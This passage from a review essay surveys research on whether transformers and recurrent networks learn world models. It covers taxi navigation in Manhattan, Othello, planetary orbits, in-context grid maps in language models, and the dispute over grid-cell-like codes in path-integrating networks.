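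The map from the random-walk model has many impossible streets. Some have a label such as "northwest" but run east, and others would need flyovers across the streets in between. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides. About a fifth of the rides were invalid, more than in the earlier tests, because the starts and destinations were distributed differently than in training. The researchers also drew maps from rides that matched the training distribution, and these contained impossible streets too.

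To test whether occasional slips could explain the incoherent map, the researchers took valid rides and mislabeled one turn in some of them, so that the share of faulty rides matched the model's. The map reconstructed from these rides was much closer to the real one, which shows that the model's errors are not just isolated mislabeled turns. But after a mislabeled turn, the rest of the ride continues from the correct intersection. A model that represented the map correctly but its own position incorrectly could keep making moves that suited another place, which would also produce strange streets.

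### Detours

The practical test was whether the models could cope with a detour. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with another legal move. Random detours used any legal move, and adversarial detours used the legal move that the model ranked lowest. The researchers made sure that the taxi could still reach its destination within the maximum length. The table shows the share of rides that stayed valid:

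| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
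| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, around 68% of rides would have no detour. The model completed 66% to 69% of its rides in this condition, which suggests that a single detour usually made a ride fail.

Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to incoherent world models, and the ranking of the models matches their scores on the compression and distinction tests. But the models also differ in their training data. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them gets no examples of a taxi recovering from one, while random walks consist mostly of wrong turns. The detour test therefore measures both the quality of a model's map and how familiar detours are from its training.

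They found the same contrast in Othello, a two-player game of placing discs on an 8×8 board. A transformer trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's choices, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally and the synthetic model completed 97%. So a transformer can pass the sceptics' tests if its training data covers enough of the environment.

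Large language models of the time did well on seating puzzles with three people but poorly on the coherence tests. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other.

### What networks fall back on in new tasks

The taxi tests evaluate a trained model on its training task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how a trained network learns a new task from very little data. Many answers fit so little data, so the one the network produces reveals its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to find. If the network has learned the environment's states, it should generalize in terms of those states.

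To apply their inductive-bias probe to Othello, the researchers give every board position a random label of 0 or 1, train the network further on 100 labelled move sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different labellings and compute two scores. The first measures how often sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and the second measures how often sequences that lead to different boards get different predictions. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

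In a simple environment with five positions in a row, where the moves are left, right and stay, all five types of network tested always ranked a legal move first. But a transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike however it was reached, and 0.68 for separating different positions. An LSTM, an older design that updates a fixed-size memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

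The most interesting result for topology is that the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the boards had the same legal next moves. The Othello transformer's score for separating boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five types of network showed such a gap in both environments. In another experiment, a network trained to output the whole board often got it wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same moves as the right one.

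A network that grouped states only in this way would represent which exits a place has but not where they lead. In the ring-shaped corridor, it could identify the pit and cell 4, which has a gap in its wall. It would represent the other five cells as one place, so its representation would be the same whether the gap was one step away or three.

The probe has weaknesses as a measure of what a network learned in its original training. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, at least as good as the trained one. Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which colour had more discs, where its accuracy was 96% against 75% for the untrained one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better to such tasks, and report unsigned correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96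 on three tasks. Correlations calculated from their published scores have the same sizes but are negative, meaning that a higher combined score went with lower accuracy across the ten trained and untrained networks. Most of this negative relationship is due to one untrained network with an extreme score. The claim that the probe predicts useful transfer depends on these correlations, though the results on grouping do not.

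### Planets and the law of gravity

In the best-known experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas they found were nonsense, such as a cosine of a cosine of one mass, and differed across all five samples of solar systems. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The researchers also ran a small test with three language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed the models a few force values without saying what they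 were, and most of the models' predictions for the rest were also poor.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to stop errors from accumulating, and varied how many past positions the network received. With only two positions, a linear probe could read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse about as well, but the force less precisely.

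The network that fits ellipses has a coherent model, though it is Kepler's description of orbits rather than Newton's explanation of them, and it predicted more accurately than the Newtonian network. So failing to find the expected model in a network does not show that the network has no coherent model. But Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by fixing the mass of the sun, which makes the strength of gravity depend on position alone. They also relied on probes and did not use interventions.

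### What newer training objectives change

Even if ordinary training gives a transformer no reason to keep a compact record of its state, a different objective might. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the random-walk taxi data with the extra task of predicting their own next internal state from the current one and the next turn. They compared this with training to predict several turns at once and with ordinary training. They trained all their models for six passes through the data, while Vafa and colleagues trained the original for one.

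| Training on random walks | Compression | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn, one pass (original study) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Next turn, six passes | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Several turns, six passes | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Next internal state, six passes | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The extra task helped, and the reconstructed map had fewer false streets. But a rough comparison across the two studies suggests that longer ordinary training accounts for most of the gain in compression, so some of the original model's incoherence was probably due to incomplete training.

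The results also weaken the link between compression and robustness. Training the model to predict several turns raised the share of valid rides under detours by ten percentage points without improving compression. Another method of predicting several turns lowered compression to 0.32, but the model completed 87% of its detoured rides, slightly more than it did after ordinary training.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, studied the harder case of training on shortest paths. They show that predicting several steps ahead makes the internal states of sequences with the same future more similar. This helps with compression but has a side effect they call "structural hallucination". In a toy example where two separate paths ended at the same state, a small network trained to predict two steps ahead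 strengthened a link from the start of one path to the middle of the other, a move it had never seen. In experiments on artificial street networks, the total probability of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 1.1% when the model predicted four steps ahead instead of one.

Their remedy is to train the network's internal forecasts to match the states it reaches later on the route. This halved the illegal probability on the artificial networks but made only small changes on the taxi data. There, compared with ordinary training, predicting eight steps ahead raised compression from 0.11 to 0.14 and the share of valid rides at a 1% chance of a detour from 0.69 to 0.73, but lowered distinction precision from 0.36 to 0.29. Switching from shortest paths to random walks made a far larger difference than any of these objectives.

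### From behaviour to internals

Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered a world model if it accepts exactly the legal sequences. By this test of outputs, the taxi models have not recovered Manhattan, whatever their internal activity looks like. The results also show that a model can find shortest routes almost perfectly and still fail after one wrong turn. This is compatible with the theorems about capable agents, because a taxi model that cannot reach its destination from an unplanned position does not succeed at a wide range of goals.

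The further claim that the network contains an incoherent map is an inference from these outputs. The reconstruction algorithm produces false streets from errors in localization as well as from errors in the map, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute the random-walk model's illegal turns to localization errors. Vafa and colleagues defended behavioural tests in 2025, arguing that researchers may be able to decode several different descriptions of the environment from the same network, and that a probe alone cannot show which of them the network will rely on when it faces something new.

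## The view that having a map and using it are separate abilities

Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal activity of the large taxi model trained on random walks (48 layers, with a residual stream of 1,600 numbers) to find out whether its illegal turns come from a wrong map or from errors in tracking its position. They found a largely accurate map of Manhattan and attribute nearly all of the illegal turns to tracking errors. They also found that reaching a destination depends on a separate mechanism, which encodes the direction of the goal.

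### Reading the map

To find how the network represents an intersection $v$, the researchers averaged the network's activity over many visits to $v$, giving $c_v$, and subtracted the average over all intersections, $\bar{c}$. They call the resulting direction, $u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$, the intersection's feature. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they chose the intersection whose average $c_v$ was closest to the current activity. At layer 18 this was correct 99.7% of the time, and accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of intersections.

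The features also encode which moves are legal. When the researchers passed each intersection's average activity to the network's output stage and counted every move above 1% probability as legal, they recovered exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections. They ran two further tests to check whether the network also stores where those moves lead.

For the probing test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass moves to predict the feature of the intersection that the move would reach. They left a quarter of the starting intersections out of training. At those intersections, the probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi didn't take. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03% of the time.

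For the steering test, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise averaged prompt, fed the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. In this test the network itself has to compute the next intersection, whereas a probe might learn to do part of that computation during its training. But the steering score is erratic. While a smaller model was learning, its top-five score fell from 59% to 32% as its probing score rose from 72% to 83%. The researchers therefore treat a high steering score as good evidence that a network encodes streets, but draw no conclusion from a low one.

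Both tests measure the share of true connections recovered, but not precision, because the researchers tried only legal moves. Still, the nearly perfect sets of legal moves suggest that the map has few false exits.

### Editing the taxi's position

The researchers then tested whether the network uses its record of position. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the activity $h$ at layer 11 to

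$$\tilde{h} = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

and checked whether the network chose the move that leads from T to the goal. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of scenes when they used the features of random intersections. In a larger run covering 4,202 intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of them.

Li and colleagues count a network as using a world model if it first computes the world model's state from the input and then computes the output from that state. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns camera images into a position on a floor plan and then uses that position to choose its movement. The edit is good evidence that the taxi model carries out the second step. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the connections between intersections, because a network could pass the test by combining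 the exits at T with the direction of the goal. Erasing a street from the internal map would test the use of connections more directly.

The network mostly updates a running estimate of its position, though it could in principle recompute the position at every step by adding up all the turns since the start. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information stored at earlier steps cut its accuracy on the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the latest of those earlier positions gave 60%, and keeping the last six gave 92%. Erasing the earlier moves instead left the accuracy at 99%.

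### The goal compass

Beckmann and colleagues call the mechanism that steers the taxi towards its destination a goal compass. They sorted the states on many rides into 16 groups by the direction of the goal, averaged the activity in each group, and combined the averages into two axes. The angle of the activity in the plane of these axes gives the direction from the taxi to the goal with a median error of 18°, compared with 90° for random guessing.

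The compass affects behaviour. When the researchers set it to a direction of their choice for up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall heading differed from that direction by a median of 18°. Removing a random plane had almost no effect, but removing the compass reduced the share of taxis reaching goals 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%, even though more than 99% of moves were still legal. A network can therefore stay on real streets and still fail to reach its destination.

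The compass encodes the direction of the goal rather than a route through the street graph. Heading towards the goal usually works in Manhattan, but a network that relied on a compass could do badly in a maze even if it had a perfect map.

Another direction in the activity controls how much the taxi wanders. Pushing the activity one way along it shortened the average successful ride from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest route, while the share of taxis that stopped at the goal fell from 95% to 89%. Pushing it the other way lengthened the average successful ride to 4.6 times the shortest route, and only 42% of taxis stopped at the goal. The stored map was the same throughout, so agents with identical maps can use them very differently.

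### Superposition and its costs

The network stores its intersections in a way that makes them easy to confuse. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions can fit only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit vastly more that are almost at right angles. In one of the paper's small networks, five features shared two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. When a feature is active, any feature that overlaps with it looks slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active together, which is true of intersections because a taxi is only ever at one of them.

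The taxi model's intersection features are packed much more tightly than its size requires. Of its 1,600 dimensions, 244 hold 90% of the variation among the 4,516 features. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48°. At that angle, if the model represents the taxi's position with a strength of 100, the intersection with the nearest feature also gets a reading of about $100 \times \cos 48° \approx 67$, even though the taxi isn't there.

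*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference between features from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. In its example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" share one set of dimensions, while "heads" and "tails" share another. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that realistic text data produces clusters of related features, which earlier work on unrelated features had not explained.

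In the taxi model, the relation between intersections that matters most is having the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues divided the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% of features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, after the psychological term for the actions a place permits. The packing limits the damage when the network mistakes its location. If it confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move will still be legal, and it can correct its position from its record of earlier moves.

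Vafa and colleagues treated the tendency to group states by their legal next moves as a sign that networks fail to learn the true states. The taxi model has this tendency but can still tell nearly all intersections apart. However, packing states together in this way protects only against errors that make the next move illegal. Suppose cell 2 of the ring-shaped corridor also had a gap in its inner wall, leading to a harmless alcove. Cells 2 and 4 would then offer the same moves, so they would be packed close together, and an agent that confused them could step into the pit.

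### From a weak signal to an illegal turn

Vafa and colleagues drew the incoherent street map from unusually difficult rides. Start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 on training rides. Because the model also reproduces the wandering in its training data, a taxi may still be far from its goal after many moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of states on ordinary rides and 5.4% on the harder ones. These states account for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

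Beckmann and colleagues measured how strongly the network's activity represents the true intersection, and the noise along the directions of other intersections. The noise grows as the ride gets longer. The signal weakens when the goal is far away, and it weakens sharply when the taxi has also made many moves. The destination itself causes part of this weakening. When the researchers kept a ride the same but replaced a nearby destination with a distant one, the signal fell in 87% of cases. They don't know why the network learned to weaken the signal this way.

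In a typical error, the true intersection's signal falls to 244 late in a long ride, about half of the 509 to which the researchers restored it in their repairs. A wrong intersection with a cosine similarity of 0.38 to the true one gets a reading of $0.38 \times 244 \approx 93$ from the overlap alone, so it becomes the most active if noise adds more than 151. At full strength, noise would have had to add more than 316. The two intersections share only about a third of their legal moves, so the network may now favour a turn that is impossible at the taxi's real position.

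Errors of this kind cause 25% of the illegal moves. In another 24%, the true intersection is still the most active, but other active intersections together promote an illegal move. In 29%, the signal is so weak that the most active intersection has almost nothing in common with the true one. A further 16% occur late in rides when a feature that promotes stopping is active and the noise is unusually high. In most of the rest, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one anyway.

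Interventions support this explanation. Removing the noise while preserving the true signal cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error. Adding the direction of a wrong intersection to healthy states also caused errors. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of these moves was legal at the added intersection. Adding a random direction made the preferred move illegal in at most 12% of cases.

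The evidence is less specific for errors in which the true intersection remains the most active. In 55% of these errors, the illegal move was legal at the most active wrong intersection. But because there are only eight possible moves, it would have been legal at a randomly chosen intersection 32% of the time.

### What the older tests measured

The same weak signals appear in the detour test. A single forced turn disturbs the model's record of position no more than a turn the model chooses. But the adversarial test forces the model's least preferred move three quarters of the time, which repeatedly sends the taxi away from its goal and along routes that training made very unlikely.

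The compression test compares the continuations a model accepts after two routes to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activity at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they changed only the destination for 60 pairs, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the rest of the ride is. A poor model can also score well by making the same mistakes after both routes. Early in training, one model scored 0.40 when only 2% of its rides on the harder pairs avoided illegal moves.

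### Repairing the position signal

If localization is the weak point, strengthening it should improve behaviour. After each move, Beckmann and colleagues added the feature of the true intersection to the activity at layer 11. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores:

| Test | Unedited model | With true position added | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides on harder pairs with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
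| Rides with adversarial detours that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit removed about two thirds of the failures on the harder pairs, which supports the localization account of the incoherent street map. It removed only a quarter of the detour failures. The remaining failures may come partly from the edit, since it adds the right signal without removing the noise. But some have nothing to do with streets. In a separate run without the edit, 11% of detoured taxis stopped at the wrong place. Localization errors cause some of the detour failures, but these results don't establish that they are the main cause. The edit is a diagnostic rather than a practical remedy, because someone has to supply the taxi's true position.

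These results are consistent with the behavioural finding that the model fails to accept all and only the legal routes, but they show that this failure is poor evidence of an incoherent map.

### Good and bad maps compared

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to five taxi models, including two smaller ones that Teoh and colleagues had trained on random walks. In the table, "position" is the share of intersections that the researchers could read with at least 90% accuracy, "streets" is the probing score, and "compass" is the median error when they steered the taxi in a chosen direction:

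| Model | Position | Streets | Compass | Legal rides on harder pairs | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

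Having a map and being able to use it can each exist largely without the other. The models trained on shortest paths have a working compass but a poor map. Without its compass, the large random-walk model still has a good map but cannot reach distant goals.

How poor the shortest-path maps look depends partly on how they are read. In a separate experiment on the model trained on exact shortest paths, a trained probe read the position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged features. Yet edits based on the probe's directions changed the model's next move as intended less often than edits based on the averaged features. So that model contains a good deal of information about position, but in a form that the researchers were less able to manipulate.

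Among the random-walk models, the small one trained in the ordinary way navigates better than the large one, even though the streets are harder to read from it. The small model confuses its position with another on 0.56% of steps and recovers within five moves 91% of the time, compared with 1.52% and 68% for the large model. This fits the view that reliable localization is separate from having a good map. However, the small model's advantage may come from its longer training rather than its size or design.

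### Training a network to predict its own next state

The best street score came from next-latent prediction, Teoh and colleagues' extra task of predicting the next internal state. A small second network $f$ makes the prediction from the transformer's final-layer state $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

Training penalizes differences between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the actual state $h_{t+1}$, and between the token probabilities computed from them. The second network isn't needed after training.

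Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and the next state perfectly, $h_t$ must be a "belief state", a summary of everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The proof works because the state gives the probabilities of the next token, and the state and that token together give the next state, so repeating these two steps generates the whole future without looking back at the original sequence.

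The states did become more compact, with one measure of how many dimensions they effectively use falling from 160 to 53. In Beckmann and colleagues' measurements, the street score was 94.8%, compared with 81.9% for an ordinary model of the same size and length of training. But detour success was only one percentage point higher, and compression rose only from 0.523 to 0.556. The model lost track of its position less than half as often, though it also recovered less often when it did. Researchers could therefore read the streets much better, but navigation improved little. The top-five score on the steering test fell from 40% to 18%, so it is unclear how much the network uses the extra information about streets.

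The method made a bigger difference to planning in another of Teoh and colleagues' experiments, where the prompt listed the links of a star-shaped graph and the network had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Networks trained with next-latent prediction solved almost every problem at all three sizes tested, while networks trained in the ordinary way did poorly.

### The order in which abilities appear

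Beckmann and colleagues also trained the small random-walk model again in the ordinary way and measured it at intervals:

| Training step | Exact legal moves | Position | Streets | Legal rides on harder pairs | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
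| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

By step 1,500, the network's features gave the exact legal moves for most intersections, and its compass was within 25° of the chosen direction. But it rarely identified individual intersections reliably, and almost all its rides on the harder pairs included an illegal move. The network seems to have first grouped intersections by their exits, then learned to distinguish those within each group. This is a single training run, so the order may differ in other networks.

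### Limits of the taxi evidence

Manhattan is a finite, deterministic environment, and even the large taxi model is small by current standards. Beckmann and colleagues leave more complex settings to future work. Their method also requires the true map in advance, because they had to label every state with its intersection before computing the features. They looked for mechanisms that people would expect a navigator to have, such as a compass. For an agent that browses the web or writes software, nobody has a complete list of states to label.

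### Language models that form a map but don't use it

A language model can also form a map of an environment that first appears in its prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can then use that map. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid or line. They then gave the models long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one in the layout or, for lines, pairs of neighbouring words. The words' usual meanings gave no clue to the layout, so the models had to infer it from this input.

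The researchers studied three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a model from the OLMo 2 family. One of their measures of the internal map was the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average activity for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar patterns. In general, the patterns came to resemble the layout as the models read more of the sequence, which replicated an earlier finding.

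In the first test, the models had to name a word that could come next in a sequence. They did this reliably when the sequence was part of their own answer, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before their reply. The internal map was at least as good in the second case, so a worse map cannot explain the difference.

The second test required the models to apply the layout to a new task. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. Accuracy reached about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid and was generally lower on a 5-by-5 grid. For a one-step rule on the smaller grid, picking any neighbour seen in the sequence would be right 33% of the time. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75% on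 the 4-by-4 grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the internal maps are largely "inert", meaning that the models encode them but cannot use them for the task. They also found that the patterns for words matched the layout less well in the examples than in the sequence. But they infer that the maps are inert because the models fail, and they didn't check this by editing the models' activity. The similarity between the patterns for neighbouring words could be a side effect of reading words that keep appearing together, in which case the models may never have had a map suited to the task.

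The taxi model regularly uses its record of position and loses track only in unusual conditions, whereas these language models had trouble using the layout even in a simple task.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some did well on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, and they could often recognize from the sequence alone that the layout was a grid. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

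## Whether grid-cell-like codes come from the task or from the experimenter's choices

Beckmann and colleagues had to work out from scratch how the taxi model encodes position. Neuroscientists, however, have already recorded cells that encode position in mammals, so they can train a network on a navigation task and check whether its units behave like those cells. Some networks do develop similar patterns, and researchers have argued since 2018 about whether the task produces them.

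### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

A place cell, found in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is in one spot or one of a few. A grid cell, found in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Each spot has six nearest neighbours, so researchers usually call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in a module have the same lattice shifted by different amounts, and the lattice spacing varies between modules.

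An animal can track its position in the dark by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why grid cells suit this task. In a code made of place cells, the active cell and the animal's step determine which cell should fire next, but the code needs a cell for every position. Cells that each fire at several random spots can encode many more positions in combination, but then the brain must learn how each combination changes with each step. A grid module avoids this problem because a given step shifts its activity in the same way everywhere.

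A place code needs twelve cells to represent a row of twelve positions. Two modules, one repeating every three positions and the other every four, need only seven cells in total, because each position activates a different pair of cells. A step to the right shifts the active cell in each module by one, wherever the animal is.

Animal experiments also link grid cells to path integration. Dorrell and Whittington cite a study in which removing a receptor from part of the mouse brain disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and made the mice worse at path integration.

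### Two experiments from 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units, whose activity at each step feeds into the next, to path-integrate in simulated arenas. The networks had to output an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Training also penalized large weights and high activity. Some units became active at regularly spaced spots, and others responded along a wall, in parallel bands or in irregular patches. Neuroscientists have found cells of all these kinds in the entorhinal cortex. But in square arenas the networks' lattices tended to be rectangular, whereas a rat's are usually triangular.

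In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a code helps an agent navigate. They first trained a recurrent network to path-integrate by outputting the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Some of its units developed grid-like patterns. They then built this network into an agent that learned by reinforcement to find goals in virtual mazes. According to the AI company DeepMind, where most of the team worked, the agent outperformed a professional game player.

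The agent also took shortcuts when the researchers opened previously closed doors. According to a commentary republished by Portside, a comparison agent that used place and head-direction cells instead did not find them. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2018), Banino took the shortcuts as evidence of vector-based navigation, in which the agent works out the direction and distance to the goal. When the researchers silenced the grid-like units, the agent navigated worse and represented that direction and distance less accurately.

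This intervention is good evidence that the agent used those units, but it is less clear that the hexagonal pattern helped. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that the units' grid scores were no higher than those of smoothed random noise. A grid score measures the sixfold symmetry of a unit's activity map. The path-integration network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been removed, the units' activity usually stayed at the values it had reached at the boundary.

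### A sweep of 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres across, varying the architecture, the training settings and the target (the form in which the network must report its position). They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

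Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). The 10% depends on the mix of settings in the sweep, so it doesn't measure how often path integration produces grids in general. But Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings that had produced grids in earlier work, which should have raised the figure.

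The target made the biggest difference:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or distance and angle | No |
| Place cells with a simple bump of activity (Gaussian) | Almost never |
| Place cells with a wider bump subtracted (difference of Gaussians) | Rarely |
| A specific variant of the subtraction (difference of softmaxes) | Yes, for suitable widths |
| The same variant, with several bumps of varying widths per cell | No |

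Most networks learned to track their position regardless of their target. Subtracting a wider bump surrounds each place cell's preferred spot with a ring of inhibition, which real place cells don't have. Real place cells can also fire in several spots of different sizes. The last target in the table imitates this, and using it removed the grids without increasing the position error.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that earlier papers by Sorscher's group described the training target as a difference of Gaussians, while the group's code used a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target the papers described, no grids appeared. They then searched the narrow range of settings in which the theory predicts grids for a difference of Gaussians. Only one of 1,086 runs matched the softmax results, and two runs that differed from it only in their random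 starting point did not.

### How the target determines the lattice

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the target matters so much. The network's units must reproduce the target through a single layer of connections, so the most useful activity patterns are those that account for most of the variation in the target. In a uniform arena, these patterns are waves. How much each wave matters depends on how quickly the target codes for two positions diverge as the positions move apart.

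To take one dimension, suppose the similarity at distance $d$ is

$$f(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

where the first term is a narrow bump and the second is the wider bump subtracted from it. The importance of a wave with frequency $k$ is then proportional to

$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

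Without the wider bump ($\alpha_I = 0$), the maximum is at $k = 0$, a flat pattern. With $\alpha_E = 1$, $\sigma_E = 10$ cm, $\alpha_I = 0.25$ and $\sigma_I = 20$ cm, the maximum is at about $k = 0.068$ per cm, a wave that repeats every 92 cm. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the experimenter's choice of width set the lattice spacing, and that each network usually had only one spacing.

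In two dimensions, waves of the favoured length can run in any direction. Sorscher and colleagues show that if activity cannot be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

The calculation doesn't involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues also obtained hexagonal patterns from a simple network that had the right targets but did no path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) found grid-like patterns in a network that had no memory and estimated location from camera images. Path integration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grid-like units in trained networks.

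### The reply and the state of the dispute

Sorscher and colleagues argue that hexagonal grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate under two simple, biologically plausible constraints, nonnegative activity and targets with an inhibitory surround. They say that training is a way to search for possible path integrators and isn't meant to imitate how grid cells develop in the brain. With a penalty on large weights, their networks could track position well beyond the walls of the training arena, which addressed one weakness of the 2018 work. Removing the most grid-like units made tracking much worse, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect.

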